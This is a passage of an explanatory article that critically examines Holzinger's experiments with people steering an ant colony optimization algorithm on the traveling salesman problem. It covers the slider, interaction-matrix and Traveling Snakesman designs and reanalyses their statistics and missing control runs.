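# Andreas Holzinger's experiments with people steering an optimization algorithm

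## The routing problem, the ant algorithm and the case for adding a person

Andreas Holzinger is a computer scientist who led a research group at the Medical University of Graz, in Austria, when he began these experiments. He works on machine learning for medicine, and especially on what people can add to an algorithm while it is running.

Between 2016 and 2019, Holzinger and his colleagues tested whether a search algorithm finds a better answer when a person intervenes while it is running. *Towards interactive Machine Learning (iML)* (Holzinger, Plass and colleagues, 2016) describes the first attempt. The algorithm imitates a colony of ants to find a short route through a set of points. In the best-known later version, students played a browser game that fed hints to the ants, and the runs with hints produced shorter routes on average. How much that means depends on how hard the task was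 and how well the algorithm performs without help.

### The traveling salesman problem

The task is the traveling salesman problem (TSP), which is to find the shortest loop that visits every point in a set once, given the distances between the points. The starting point doesn't matter, so n points can be visited in (n − 1)! orders. If distances are the same in both directions, reversing the order gives the same loop, which leaves (n − 1)!/2 different tours. In 2016, Holzinger and colleagues used a standard test case of 14 cities in Burma, which has 13!/2, or about 3.1 billion, possible tours. With 28 points, there are about 5 × 10²⁷.

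Dynamic programming can find the exact shortest tour without checking every tour. The technique builds long solutions out of stored shorter ones. For each combination of points already visited and point reached last, it keeps only the shortest path, because the order of the earlier points doesn't affect the rest of the tour. The number of steps grows roughly as n² × 2ⁿ, where n is the number of points. For fourteen points that is about 3.2 million steps, which an ordinary laptop finishes in a fraction of a second.

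The same formula gives 210 billion steps for 28 points and about 2 × 10²⁰ for 56. The term NP-hard relates to this kind of growth. A problem is NP-hard if a fast method for it would yield a fast method for every problem in NP, the large class of problems whose proposed solutions a computer can check quickly. A fast method is one that runs in polynomial time, meaning that its running time grows no quicker than some fixed power of the size of the case, such as n² or n³. Nobody knows a polynomial method that solves every case of the TSP. In 2016 Holzinger and colleagues defined NP-hard to mean that no such method exists, which nobody has proved. *A glass-box interactive machine learning approach for solving NP-hard problems* (Holzinger, Plass and colleagues, 2017) states more carefully that such a method is very unlikely to exist.

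NP-hardness concerns all cases of a problem as they grow, so it doesn't imply that any particular case is hard. Small cases can be easy, and even some large ones have been solved. The 2016 paper mentions a tour of 24,978 places in Sweden, about 72,500 kilometers long. Mathematicians proved in 2004 that no shorter one exists, but this took an enormous amount of computing. To get a good route quickly, people use a heuristic, a rule that usually gives a good solution without guaranteeing the best one. The simplest for the TSP is always to go to the nearest unvisited point.

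### The ant algorithm

Ant colony optimization (ACO) is a family of heuristics that the computer scientist Marco Dorigo started in the early 1990s. In *Ant Colony Optimization*, Dorigo and Stützle trace the idea to laboratory work on real ants, which lay a chemical called pheromone as they walk and tend to follow it. When biologists connected a nest to a food source with a bridge that had a short and a long branch, in most trials all the ants ended up on the short one. Ants that happened to take the short branch came back first, so pheromone built up there sooner and drew the others.

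In the program, pheromone is a number stored on each link between two points. Every link gets a starting amount, and the algorithm then repeats the same round:

1. Each simulated ant starts at a random point and moves from point to point, never to one it has already visited, until it has closed a tour.
2. The pheromone on every link shrinks by a fixed fraction. This is evaporation, and it makes old choices lose influence.
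3. Ants deposit new pheromone on the links of their tours. In the original version, Ant System, each ant adds 1 divided by the length of its tour, so that short tours add more.
4. If one of the new tours is shorter than any before it, the program stores it as the best so far.

After the last round, the program returns the stored tour. A misleading hint can therefore waste rounds, but it cannot spoil a good tour the ants have already found.

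Everything else turns on how an ant picks its next point. An ant at point i moves to point j with probability

$$p_{ij} = \frac{\tau_{ij}^{\alpha}\,(1/d_{ij})^{\beta}}{\sum_{l}\tau_{il}^{\alpha}\,(1/d_{il})^{\beta}}$$

where τ is the pheromone on the link, d is its length, and the sum runs over all the points the ant has not yet visited. The exponents α and β set how much pheromone and distance count. With α = 0 only distance matters, and with β = 0 only pheromone.

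In an example that Holzinger and colleagues use, an ant can go to four points, A, B, D and E, with chances of 30, 40, 10 and 20 percent. They start from the chances. The pheromone and distances in this table are one set of values that would produce them, with α = 1 and β = 2:

| Next point | Pheromone | Distance | Weight | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | 1 | 3 | 30% |
| B | 16 | 2 | 4 | 40% |
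| D | 1 | 1 | 1 | 10% |
| E | 8 | 2 | 2 | 20% |

The program draws a random number between 0 and 1. Below 0.3 the ant goes to A, from 0.3 to 0.7 to B, from 0.7 to 0.8 to D, and otherwise to E. B is twice as far away as A and is still the likelier choice, because earlier tours have left over five times as much pheromone on the way there. If the pheromone on the link to D doubled, its weight would be 2 out of a new total of 11, and its chance would rise from 10 to 18 percent. Pheromone is also what a person changes in most of Holzinger's experiments. (The 2016 and 2017 papers describe a variant, Ant Colony System, in which an ant sometimes skips the draw and simply takes the link with the highest weight.)

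Dorigo and Stützle acknowledge that Ant System could not compete with the best methods for the TSP. In *MAX–MIN Ant System*, Stützle and Hoos (2000) presented a stronger version, MMAS, which Holzinger's group later used in the browser game. In MMAS, only one ant deposits pheromone after each round, either the one with the best tour of that round or the one with the best tour so far. This concentrates the search around good tours, but it can also make the search stagnate. Once one link out of each point has far more pheromone than the others, the ants build the same tour over and over.

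Three further features of MMAS work against this. The program keeps every link's pheromone between a lower and an upper limit, so no link's chance of being chosen ever falls to zero. It starts all links at the upper limit, so the ants hardly favor any link in the early rounds. With evaporation of 2 percent a round, a link outside the reinforced tours still has about 82 percent of its starting pheromone after ten rounds. The program also occasionally resets the pheromone when the search seems stuck, so that the ants explore afresh.

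Stützle and Hoos set the upper limit for a link at 1/(ρL), where L is the length of the best tour so far, because a link that gains 1/L in every round and loses a fraction ρ levels off at that value. To set the lower limit, they choose how likely an ant should be to rebuild the best tour once the search has settled. If that probability is 5 percent and there are fourteen points, the ant must take the favored link with a probability of about 81 percent at each of fourteen choices (0.81^14 is about 0.05). The ant has seven points to choose from on average, so the lower limit is about 4 percent of the upper one if distances are ignored.

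According to Dorigo and Stützle, ACO algorithms do best when the program also improves each finished tour by local search, for instance by replacing two links with two others wherever that makes the tour shorter. Without this step, an ant algorithm misses easy improvements, so a person who then shortens its tours may be adding only what a few lines of code would have added.

### Why put a person inside the algorithm?

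Holzinger's argument starts from medicine. Automatic machine learning (aML), his term for algorithms that run without human intervention, does well when examples are plentiful. The 2017 paper cites a neural network that matched 21 dermatologists at classifying skin cancers after training on 129,450 clinical images. Doctors who treat a rare disease have no such collection. Many tasks in medical computing are also hard searches, such as finding groups of similar patients when each record has a great many attributes, or anonymizing records without destroying the information in them. People often learn from a handful of examples, and experienced doctors make reliable diagnoses by rules they cannot put into words. They cannot program these rules in advance, so Holzinger wants them to intervene while the algorithm runs.

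He calls this interactive machine learning (iML) and defines it as algorithms that interact with agents, who may be people, and improve their learning through that interaction. In iML, the person has to change something inside the algorithm between steps. Holzinger regards labelling the data beforehand or checking the result afterwards as ordinary supervised learning. He and his colleagues conceded in 2016 that there was "little quantitative evidence" that iML works.

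The argument rests on scarce data and hard search, and the TSP can test only the second. In a routing problem, no examples are missing. The program has every distance from the start and would find the best tour by itself with unlimited time. A person also can't apply medical experience to a field of dots. The evidence on human learning that Holzinger and colleagues discuss at most length comes from a task quite different from routing. Forty people saw a series of curves and had to extend them, which standard statistical models do badly. Someone who can continue a curve may not be able to see which link in a route is wrong. Studies of people drawing routes by eye are more relevant.

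The 2017 paper also makes a much bolder claim, that a doctor can help in "solving problems which otherwise would remain NP-hard". This misunderstands what NP-hard means. A doctor who points out a good link in one fourteen-point case helps with that case but leaves every other case as hard as it was. Even a fast method for all cases would leave the TSP NP-hard by definition, and would show that NP-hard problems can be tractable.

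A milder claim in both papers is that human expertise can help to cut down an exponentially large search space by heuristics. This claim is sensible and testable. The person steers the search toward a promising region and gives up any guarantee about the rest. But Holzinger and colleagues put the best range for intuitive decisions at about 10 to 150 points, because people lose track of the whole beyond that, and NP-hardness concerns what happens as the number of points grows without limit. The ready-made test cases in their 2016 tool also had known best solutions, so nobody needed a person to solve them. They were useful for measuring how close a heuristic comes to the best solution.

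The other supporting claim is that the TSP matters for medicine because of protein folding. The 2016 paper says the TSP appears in the search for a protein's folded shape, and the 2017 paper extends the connection to cancer research. Both cite *On the Complexity of Protein Folding*, by Crescenzi, Goldman and colleagues, which proves a much narrower result. Its model reduces the twenty kinds of building block in a protein to two, written 0 and 1, and lays the chain out on a flat square grid. A fold scores a point for every pair of 1s that are neighbors on the grid but not in the chain. Finding the highest-scoring fold is NP-complete, which means that it is NP-hard and also belongs to NP. *On the Complexity of Protein Folding* also outlines a three-dimensional version, and it calls the flat model "presumably a vast simplification" of what happens in actual proteins.

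The proof does involve a close relative of the TSP, the Hamilton cycle problem, which asks whether a network contains a closed path through every node exactly once. But Crescenzi and colleagues translate cases of that problem into folding cases to show that folding is at least as hard. This does not turn protein folding into a routing problem. They add that their translation does not preserve approximation in any interesting way. An ant algorithm offers only approximation, so their proof gives no way to turn a method for finding nearly shortest routes into one for finding nearly best folds. Dorigo and Stützle mention work that applies ants directly to the flat folding model, which would have been a closer test. The 2017 paper lists better medical reasons to care about the TSP, including DNA sequencing and constructing evolutionary trees.

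Protein structure prediction has since advanced through automation. AlphaFold, an AI system from Google DeepMind, is regularly competitive with laboratory experiments in accuracy, and the *AlphaFold Protein Structure Database*, from Google DeepMind and EMBL-EBI, contains more than 260 million of its predictions. The hardness proof is still valid because it concerns the worst cases of a simplified model, not the proteins that occur in nature.

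## Three ways to let a person steer the ants

Holzinger's group designed three ways for a person to intervene while the ants are searching. In a browser tool from 2016, the user sets the pheromone on a link by hand. In a design from 2017, the user chooses where a share of the ants go instead of changing the pheromone. In the later browser game, the player only steers a snake, and the program turns the snake's route into pheromone.

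### A slider for pheromone

The user of the 2016 tool clicks on an empty map to place cities, or loads a standard test case, and the program draws a line between every pair of cities. While the ants run, blue lines show the pheromone, thicker where there is more of it, and a green line shows the shortest tour so far. To intervene, the user pauses the program, picks two cities, moves a slider to raise or lower the pheromone between them, and lets the ants continue. For test cases with a known best tour, a button draws that tour in red after the run.

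Holzinger and colleagues point out that the slider changes only the probability that ants take a link, so using it may not lead to a shorter tour. Its effect can also evaporate, and the user then has to set the pheromone again. Under the update rules they describe, a boost to a link fades faster the more ants cross it. Each ant that crosses moves the link's pheromone 10 percent of the way back toward the starting level. If 20 of 30 ants cross a boosted link in one round, only about 12 percent of the boost remains (0.9^20). The program then adds pheromone only to links in the best tour so far. A boost therefore lasts only if the link was already in the best tour or the boost soon leads to a new one.

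Their one demonstration uses Burma14, a test case of 14 cities in Burma whose best tour includes the link between cities 1 and 10. With 20 ants and 250 rounds, they report, the algorithm is very unlikely to find that tour by itself. Its chances improve with 40 ants and 500 rounds. They then raised the pheromone on link 1–10 and lowered it on the surrounding links after rounds 10, 60, 100 and 150. With this help, the algorithm had a "high probability" of finding the best tour within 250 rounds. They concluded that a person can cut the number of rounds from 500 to 250.

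The evidence for this is thin. Holzinger and colleagues don't report the number of runs or users, and they don't estimate either probability. They show two pictures, one of an unaided run that missed the best tour and one of an aided run that found it. Ant algorithms make random choices, so two runs can differ by luck. If the ants found the best tour in one unaided run out of five and the help did nothing, the unaided run would still fail and the aided run succeed 16 percent of the time.

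The details don't quite match either. The description of the set-up lists 30 ants, but the pictures come from runs with 20, and the four interventions become three in the discussion. The comparison also changes both the number of ants and the number of rounds. Forty ants build 20,000 tours in 500 rounds, while 20 ants build 5,000 in 250, so the person would have saved three quarters of the work rather than half. But a computer can build the 15,000 tours saved, each of 14 cities, in a fraction of a second, which is less time than anyone needs to pause the program and move a slider.

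The bigger problem is that Holzinger and colleagues already knew that link 1–10 lay on the best tour. The demonstration shows that the ants respond to a correct hint, as expected from how they choose links, but not that a person can find one by looking at the map. To test that, the experimenters would have had to hide the best tour from the users and compare their hints with boosts to randomly chosen links.

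Their estimate that human intuition works best with about 10 to 150 cities is a guess, since they report no tests of people on maps of different sizes. The tool draws every possible link, so 10 cities produce 45 lines and 150 produce 11,175. With 150 cities, someone who intervenes three or four times would act on only a tiny part of the map. For larger maps, they suggest dividing the cities into clusters first. They left the person's cost, reliability and subjectivity to later studies.

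### Sending a share of the ants

In 2017, Holzinger and colleagues let the person influence the ants' choices instead of the pheromone. They wanted to avoid "flooding with pheromones", which can happen if a user overuses the slider and the ants crowd onto a link whether or not it is any good. The user now fills in a table, the Human-Interaction-Matrix, with the probability of sending an ant from one point to another. They call the way each ant applies these entries the Human-Impact-Factor. The user can also block a link completely.

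The ants still lay pheromone by the usual rules. A link that the user recommends gains a lasting advantage only if it appears in a best tour, so the pheromone levels still reflect what has worked.

In their example, an ant stands at point C, and the user has entered 50 percent for B and 10 percent for E. Without the user, the ant would go to A, B, D and E with chances of 30, 40, 10 and 20 percent, the same four-way choice that illustrated the ants' rule earlier. The program draws a random number between 0 and 1. Below 0.5 the ant goes to B, and from 0.5 to 0.6 it goes to E. Above 0.6 the ant decides by its own rule, but B and E are no longer available. Its own chances for A and D were 30 and 10 percent, a ratio of three to one, so it now goes to A with a probability of 75 percent and to D with 25 percent. Multiplying these by the remaining 40 percent gives the overall chances:

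| Next point | Ants alone | User's entry | Ants with the user |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 30% | none | 30% |
| B | 40% | 50% | 50% |
| D | 10% | none | 10% |
| E | 20% | 10% | 10% |

Holzinger and colleagues don't mention that a user can drive ants away from a link while trying to recommend it, because an entry replaces the ants' own chance of taking the link instead of adding to it. A user who enters 10 percent for E presumably wants to recommend E, but the entry halves the number of ants that go there. The problem gets worse as the search settles. If the ants already take a good link 80 percent of the time, a user who agrees with them and enters 50 percent drives 30 ants in every hundred away from it. To avoid this, the user would have to know the ants' current chances, which are harder to judge on the sketched screen than in the 2016 tool because the screen draws all the lines with the same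 width.

The entries also don't evaporate, so a mistake keeps affecting the tours until the user notices it. If the user wrongly enters 50 percent between B and C in both directions, about half the tours in every round will contain the bad link.

It is also unclear how the matrix and the factor combine. In the example, each entry acts directly as a probability. But in the program outline and on the sketched screen, the factor is a single number that the user sets with a slider, and it determines how often the matrix applies. If the slider is at 0.5 and the entry for B is 50 percent, an ant might go to B half the time or a quarter of the time, and anyone rebuilding the system would have to choose between the two.

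Both published versions describe a design but report no measured trial with users. In the 2017 version, Holzinger and his coauthors thank colleagues and students for testing the algorithms online but give no results. The experimental results section of the 2019 journal version only works through the example above, but Holzinger and his coauthors conclude that their approach "successfully improves the quality of the solutions".

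Both versions also return to the idea of clusters. In their example, two copies of Burma14 are placed side by side, making 28 points, and each copy is solved separately. The two loops are then joined by removing a link from each and adding two links between them. This can work well if the clusters are far apart, but it doesn't guarantee the best tour, even if both loops are as short as possible. The best path that enters a cluster at one point and leaves at another may visit the points in a different order from the best loop.

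### Turning a snake's route into pheromone

In the browser game, Traveling Snakesman, the player steers a snake by mouse or touchscreen to eat all the apples scattered over the screen as quickly as possible. Each apple is a point in a routing problem. Kickmeier-Rust and Holzinger (2019) describe the program behind the game in *Interactive Ant Colony Optimization to Support Adaptation in Serious Games*, an article about games made for teaching. The ants first search for five rounds using MMAS, the algorithm that keeps pheromone between two limits. Each time the snake eats an apple, the program multiplies by 5 the pheromone on the link from the previous apple, and the ants search for five more rounds. This continues until no apples are left. To avoid delays, they limited the algorithm to 175 rounds.

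Holzinger and his colleagues describe the changes to the pheromone as intentional, but the players are just trying to finish quickly and don't realize that they are changing anything. They can take part without understanding pheromone, but they can't choose which hints to give. Someone with a slider can mark the one link they feel sure about. In the game, every link between apples that the snake travels gets the same boost, including a long detour to an apple that the player had overlooked. In one version, the program also recommends the next apple by picking the link with the most pheromone, so a player who follows that advice only strengthens what the ants already prefer.

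In the four-way choice, doubling the pheromone on the link to D raised its chance from 10 to 18 percent. Multiplying the pheromone by 5 would raise the chance to about 36 percent (5 out of 14), and multiplying it by 10 would raise it to about 53 percent (10 out of 19). In both this example and the game, a link's weight falls with the square of its length, so five times as much pheromone has the same effect as dividing the link's length by about 2.2.

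The group first doubled the pheromone, which had no significant effect. After trying several other values, they settled on the factor of 5, which improved the results significantly. Larger factors made the results worse, which the group explains by saying that a player's mistakes then had too much influence. This is plausible, because if D is a bad choice, a factor of 10 leaves fewer than half of the ants for the three better ones.

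But the group published no figures for the other factors and didn't say whether the main comparison includes the games they used to choose the factor. If it does, the comparison somewhat favors the person-assisted runs, because the group picked the factor that happened to suit those games.

There is also a technical gap. MMAS starts every link at the upper pheromone limit, and in the original algorithm Stützle and Hoos cut any higher value back to the limit after each round. With the game's evaporation of 2 percent a round, even a link that no good tour uses still has about 90 percent of its starting pheromone after the first five rounds. Multiplying that by 5 gives about four and a half times the limit. Kickmeier-Rust and Holzinger describe both the limits and the boost, but they don't explain what the program does when the two conflict. There are at least three possibilities:

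- The program cuts the boosted value back immediately. An early boost then adds at most 11 percent to the link's pheromone, and the chance of going to D rises from 10 to about 11 percent. The full factor of 5 fits under the limit only once a link has gone without reinforcement for about 80 rounds.
- The program cuts the value back after the next round, as in the original algorithm. The ants then follow the full boost for one round out of five.
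- The program exempts boosted links from the limit. Evaporation then needs about 80 rounds to bring the pheromone back down to the limit, which is almost half of the 175 rounds allowed.

In the first of these experiments, the player would have hardly any influence early in the game, while in the third, the player's early choices would dominate much of the search. The group's results with larger factors are some evidence against the first. If the program cut boosts back immediately, a factor of 5 would already take most links to the limit, so a factor of 10 could hardly have made things worse.

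MMAS starts slowly by design, and Stützle and Hoos tested whether this helps by starting the links at the lower limit instead of the upper one. On a case with 318 cities, tours were on average 0.75 percent longer than the best one with the upper-limit start and 1.68 percent longer with the lower-limit start. On a case with 51 cities, the starting level made practically no difference.

Those runs lasted up to 2,500 rounds, though, while the game stops after at most 175. Stützle and Hoos also found that when the ants can build only a few tours, faster evaporation gives better results, because the search concentrates sooner on the best tours found so far. A strong boost to any reasonably good set of links would concentrate the search too. The player's hints might therefore help partly by speeding up a slow algorithm, and a higher evaporation rate could have the same effect without a player.

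## The Traveling Snakesman experiment and what its comparison shows

The group had tried to turn the routing task into a game before Traveling Snakesman. *Interactive Machine Learning (iML)* (Holzinger, Plass and Kickmeier-Rust, 2016) describes a game in which players shortened a route by changing the pheromone on its links themselves. Runs with help did better on two of three test sets, with an average of 2.4 interventions. But the two-page abstract doesn't give route lengths or the number of players, and even useless interventions would do better on at least two of three sets half the time. For the snake game, the group published route lengths and statistical tests.

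### The same games in three papers

Three papers report these results. In the main one, the group writes that 26 students played 95 games. In a second paper, and again in the conference paper *Teaming up with Artificial Intelligence* (2019), Kickmeier-Rust and Holzinger describe an online study to which they "invited people", also with 95 games. The averages, standard deviations and test results are identical to the last digit in all three. The results come from the same games, so the other two papers don't replicate the main one.

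The game has three levels, each with its own layout of apples. Kickmeier-Rust and Holzinger made the levels harder by arranging the apples in fewer distinct clusters. They also rotated the layouts, which changes how a level looks but not the distances between the apples. The published tests imply 39 games on level 1 and about 28 on each of the other two.

For every game, the group also ran MMAS without a player and compared the shortest tours the ants found with and without the player's hints. They used the player's own route only as a source of hints.

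Kickmeier-Rust and Holzinger asked players to aim for a high score. The group states only in the main paper that players did not know they were changing the pheromone, and calls the changes intentional in the other two. Players were solving a slightly different problem from the ants. A level ends at the last apple, so a player has no reason to finish near the start, while ants in the standard algorithm look for a closed loop.

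### Shorter routes by one to three percent

On average, the person-assisted runs were shorter on all three levels. The table gives lengths in thousands of the game's units, which the group doesn't explain. The standard deviation, in brackets, indicates how far a typical run lies from the average. The last column is recomputed from the published averages.

| Level | Algorithm-only average | Person-assisted average | Reduction |
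|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4,490 (110) | 4,376 (94) | 2.5% |
| 2 | 36,281 (855) | 35,839 (723) | 1.2% |
| 3 | 44,248 (713) | 43,233 (865) | 2.3% |

The group also reports a "relative improvement" of .1394, .1021 and .0814 for the three levels. These numbers are meant as shares of the gap between the shortest and the longest algorithm-only run, not as percentage reductions in route length. Suppose that unassisted routes range from 100 to 120 and average 110, and that hints bring the average down to 108. The relative improvement is then 2 out of 20, or .10, although the routes are less than 2 percent shorter.

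The formula that Kickmeier-Rust and Holzinger print for improvement measures how far an assisted route lies above the shortest unassisted one, so a longer route would count as a bigger improvement. They probably meant the distance below the unassisted average. Even then, the published figure of 8 percent for level 3 is too low. The average gain there is about 1.01 million units. For that to be 8 percent of the gap between the longest and shortest runs, the gap would have to be about 12.5 million units, or more than 17 standard deviations. With 28 runs, it can't be more than about 7.3 standard deviations, so the improvement should be at least 19 percent.

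The results for the best single tours are more mixed than the averages. The best assisted tour was 0.6 percent shorter than the best one the algorithm found alone on level 1 and 2.7 percent shorter on level 3, but about 1.5 percent longer on level 2. These tours matter more than averages to someone who only wants one good route, but each comes from a single lucky run and would probably change if the group repeated the experiment.

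With the players' help, the ants found shorter routes than the players did themselves, so they didn't just copy the players' routes. They could use the good links and drop the bad ones, which is how the method is supposed to work.

Kickmeier-Rust and Holzinger also compared the links that players and ants chose, and found that they tended to differ. The average step from one apple to the next was about equally long for both, but players took by far the longest steps. Kickmeier-Rust and Holzinger suggest that accepting long steps may be an advantage. The long steps could also result from players leaving an apple behind and having to come back for it.

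### Do the statistics hold up?

Because the ants choose at random, differences of one to three percent could be luck. The group's main test is an analysis of variance, which compares the difference between the two conditions with the scatter among runs. The result was F = 33.95, and chance alone would produce a value this large less than once in a thousand experiments. Recomputing an ordinary analysis of variance from the published averages and standard deviations gives about 34, which is consistent with the reported result.

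The group calls its test a repeated-measures analysis, which accounts for the same person contributing several results. However, the recomputed value comes from treating all 190 runs as independent, so the group seems to have done that too. The group also reports 189 error degrees of freedom, the number of independent pieces of information left for estimating the scatter. That is the number of runs minus one. It should be 184, because the analysis estimates six averages, but the mistake makes no practical difference.

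Treating the runs as independent is more of a problem. If 26 students played 39 games on level 1, at least 13 of these games were repeats, and a student who replays a level can learn its layout. Still, the assisted runs vary about as much as the unassisted ones. This suggests that most of the variation comes from the ants' random choices rather than differences between players, so the repeats would have a limited effect on the comparison. The group could check this by averaging each student's games before comparing them with the unassisted runs, but they haven't published results by student.

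For each level, the group tested whether the assisted runs differed from the average of the unassisted runs. This test treats the unassisted average as exact, although it is an estimate from a few dozen random runs. A two-sample test accounts for random variation in both sets of runs. In both tests, t is the difference between the averages divided by its standard error, and with this many runs a value above about 2 is significant at the usual 5 percent level.

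| Level | Published t | Same test, recomputed | Two-sample test, recomputed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7.5 | 7.5 | 4.9 |
| 2 | 4.3 | 3.2 | 2.1 |
| 3 | 3.3 | 6.2 | 4.8 |

The published t-value follows from the published averages and standard deviations on level 1, but not on levels 2 and 3. The group's rescaling can't explain this, because dividing all lengths on a level by the same number leaves t unchanged. Either these two t-values are wrong or some of the averages and standard deviations are. The degrees of freedom for the three tests also correspond to 94 games in total instead of 95. The published t-value for level 3 is too low, so the errors don't all favor the group's conclusion.

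In the two-sample tests, the assisted runs are still significantly better on every level. If the threshold were adjusted for testing three levels, levels 1 and 3 would pass easily, but level 2, with a p-value of about .04, would fail. Unless the averages themselves are misprints, the ants did find shorter routes in the games with a player.

### What were the players up against?

The baseline for the assisted runs is less clear. In the main paper, the group writes that they started one independent algorithm-only run for each game. Kickmeier-Rust and Holzinger write that they compared the assisted result with the shortest route from five runs before each session. Both descriptions come with the same figures, so at least one is wrong.

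Kickmeier-Rust and Holzinger report that players improved the result in about two thirds of the cases, and substantially in only about one third. How impressive this is depends on whether they were compared with a single unassisted run or the best of five. A player whose hints did nothing would beat a single run half the time, so two thirds would be a modest success. Against the best of five, that player would win only one time in six, and two thirds would be impressive. However, the program runs five rounds before play begins, and "five runs" may be a slip for those five rounds. The assisted ants would then have had up to 35 times as long to search, making the comparison worthless. The main paper's description of a separate run is evidence against this.

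Even with one full run per game, the two conditions may not have had the same number of rounds. Kickmeier-Rust and Holzinger capped the rounds at 175 to make the conditions comparable, but the assisted ants may not have reached the cap. They ran for five rounds before play and five after each apple, which adds up to 175 only if there are 34 apples. With fewer apples, they would have had fewer rounds to search than the unassisted ants, unless the program let them continue after the last apple. A shorter search would make the players' contribution more impressive, but none of the three papers gives the final number of rounds for either condition.

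The unassisted ants also did rather badly. The group doesn't report the shortest possible tour for any of the three layouts, but it can't be longer than the shortest tour anyone found. By that measure, the average tour was at least 6 to 7 percent longer than necessary without assistance, and at least 4 to 5 percent longer with it. Stützle and Hoos ran MMAS for much longer, and it came within 1 percent of the best tour even with 318 cities. Because the unassisted algorithm in this experiment stopped so far from the best tour, any kind of help had a lot of room to improve the result.

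A simple way to get a shorter route without a player is to run the algorithm several times and keep the best result. If the unassisted route lengths follow a bell curve and each came from a single run, then on level 1 the best of five unassisted runs would, on average, be slightly shorter than the average assisted route. Level 2 would take two runs and level 3 would take eight. The group acknowledges that the algorithm is faster without a player but reports no times, so it is unclear how many extra runs would fit into one game.

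### The missing control runs

The assisted runs differed from the unassisted ones in two ways. Somebody had chosen a route, and the program had multiplied the pheromone on a whole series of links by 5. To find out how much the choice of route contributed, the group would have needed runs with the same boosts but without a person's choices:

- **Random links.** The program boosts the links of a randomly ordered route, one after another. If this also shortened the tours, the disturbance itself would be useful, perhaps because it keeps the ants from settling too early. This seems unlikely, since most links in a random route are poor, but it is the simplest check.
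- **The nearest unvisited apple.** The program boosts the route that always goes to the nearest apple left. If that worked as well as a player's route, the ants would only need a roughly sensible route, which a computer can produce at once.
- **Local search.** The program adds the step that Dorigo and Stützle recommend for improving finished tours. Kickmeier-Rust and Holzinger mention it as an optional part of MMAS, but their outline of the game's program doesn't include it. If the players' advantage disappeared with this step, they would have been fixing mistakes that a standard routine fixes anyway.

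The nearest-apple run is probably the most important of the three. Players in a hurry often go to a nearby apple next, so many of their links would match the program's. Only the difference between the two could be credited to more sophisticated play.

The group chose the factor 5 by trial, so it should have tested that value on new games. It also doesn't report how many of the 95 games used the version that recommends the next apple. In that version, some of the "human" hints may have come from the ants.

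The control runs listed above need no people, so they avoid the problem Holzinger (2015) described. He warned that evaluations with people in the loop are very hard or even impossible to replicate, because people are subjective and differ from one another. Even the assisted runs are easier to repeat than he feared, because players in the version without recommendations don't respond to what the ants are doing. The group could record each player's route once and replay it to fresh ants a thousand times. This would remove nearly all the luck on the ants' side and show which players' routes helped and which did harm.

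### How good are current TSP solvers?

In the main paper, the group concludes that its approach can "enhance the results provided by the current TSP solvers". The experiment tested a short run of one ant algorithm, apparently without local search. It didn't include any of the leading solvers, which already performed far better in 2019.

Concorde, a program that finds shortest tours and proves they are the shortest, had solved an 85,900-point case from chip design in 2005/06, according to the University of Waterloo's *Optimal 85,900-Point Tour*. In early 2025, researchers used a table of more than three billion travel times to prove that they had the shortest walking tour of 81,998 bars in South Korea along real roads and paths. The walk would take 178 days, according to the University of Waterloo's *Shortest-possible walking tour to 81,998 bars in South Korea*.

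To prove such a result, the solver splits the possible tours into smaller and smaller groups. For each group, it calculates a length that no tour in the group can beat. If that length is no shorter than the best known tour, the solver can discard the whole group without checking each tour. A good starting tour therefore saves a lot of work. For the Korean bars, that tour came from LKH+MERGE, which builds on a heuristic program by Keld Helsgaun. It had found a tour of the optimal length about two months before the proof was complete. For 40,426 stops in Japan, the same heuristic needed sixteen hours to find a tour that later turned out to be the shortest possible.

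These cases have tens of thousands of stops, far more than anyone could play through in the snake game. A tour of 383 Korean mountain peaks is a fairer comparison. The University of Waterloo's *More Tours of South Korea* reports that solving it took 0.88 seconds on a desktop computer, including the proof that the tour is optimal. If 175 rounds cover a complete game, the game's layouts have at most 34 apples.

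Holzinger's group didn't set out to build the fastest solver, and a weak algorithm can be a reasonable place to study how hints work. But the results don't carry over to strong algorithms. A solver that already finds the shortest possible tour can't find a shorter one with a player's help. A hint could at most save it some time, and on layouts this small, that would be less than a second. Concorde is available as a free phone app, so the group could still compute the shortest tour for each of its three layouts and report how much of the gap to it the players closed.

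## Whether human judgment explains the gain

Holzinger's group thinks the players helped because they could see the whole layout at once. An ant picks one link at a time, while a person notices groups of apples and gets some idea of the route's overall shape. Kickmeier-Rust and Holzinger connect this to Gestalt psychology, which studies how people perceive separate elements as a whole, such as seeing a face in two dots and a line. They ask for more research on the mechanism, but they write that the study "has confirmed our initial hypothesis" about human cognition and intuition. The study confirmed at most that the routes got shorter, because the group never varied how much of the layout a player could see.

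The contrast with the ants is also slightly overstated. Each ant chooses only among the links in front of it, but the pheromone comes from complete tours, so after enough rounds it reflects the whole layout. If players help because they can see the whole layout, their hints should help most in the early rounds, before the pheromone reflects it. The group could test this by replaying only the players' early hints, or only their late ones, in new runs of the algorithm.

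### How good are people at drawing short routes?

People do well at this task without training. Best (2005), in *A Model of Fast Human Performance on a Computationally Hard Problem*, summarizes experiments in which people connected points on a screen with a mouse and could not undo a move. On randomly scattered points, they did as follows:

| Points | Average excess over the shortest tour | Average time |
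|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.7% | 15 seconds |
| 20 | 4.1% | 29 seconds |
| 30 | 5.0% | 52 seconds |

The layout of the points matters as well as their number. On 20-point problems that the psychologists James MacGregor and Thomas Ormerod designed in 1996, people's tours were 8.2 percent too long.

The snake game probably had no more than 34 apples, and the unassisted ants' tours were at least 6 to 7 percent too long on average. Someone drawing a tour carefully could plausibly have matched or beaten them. That makes the group's explanation more credible, although such a result would reflect the short ant runs as much as human ability. But the players were racing a snake around the screen rather than drawing carefully.

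How well people do on larger maps is less clear. According to the abstract of a 2025 talk, *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Human Cognition for Solving the Travelling Salesperson Problem*, people come within 10 percent of the shortest tour for up to 120 points. But in *Investigating the role of the visual system*, Sajedinia, Pizlo and Hélie (2019) found that people's tours averaged 12.6 percent longer than the shortest with only 50 points. The participants were students who solved 30 such maps for course credit and got no feedback, so boredom may explain some of the difference.

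### A view of the whole or a series of short moves?

Psychologists disagree about how people choose a tour through a set of points. MacGregor and Ormerod compared human tours with those produced by three simple rules, including always going to the nearest unvisited point. They concluded that the rules explained little and that people relied on perception. In their 2017 paper, Holzinger and colleagues write that two experiments by Best and Simon in 2000 confirmed this.

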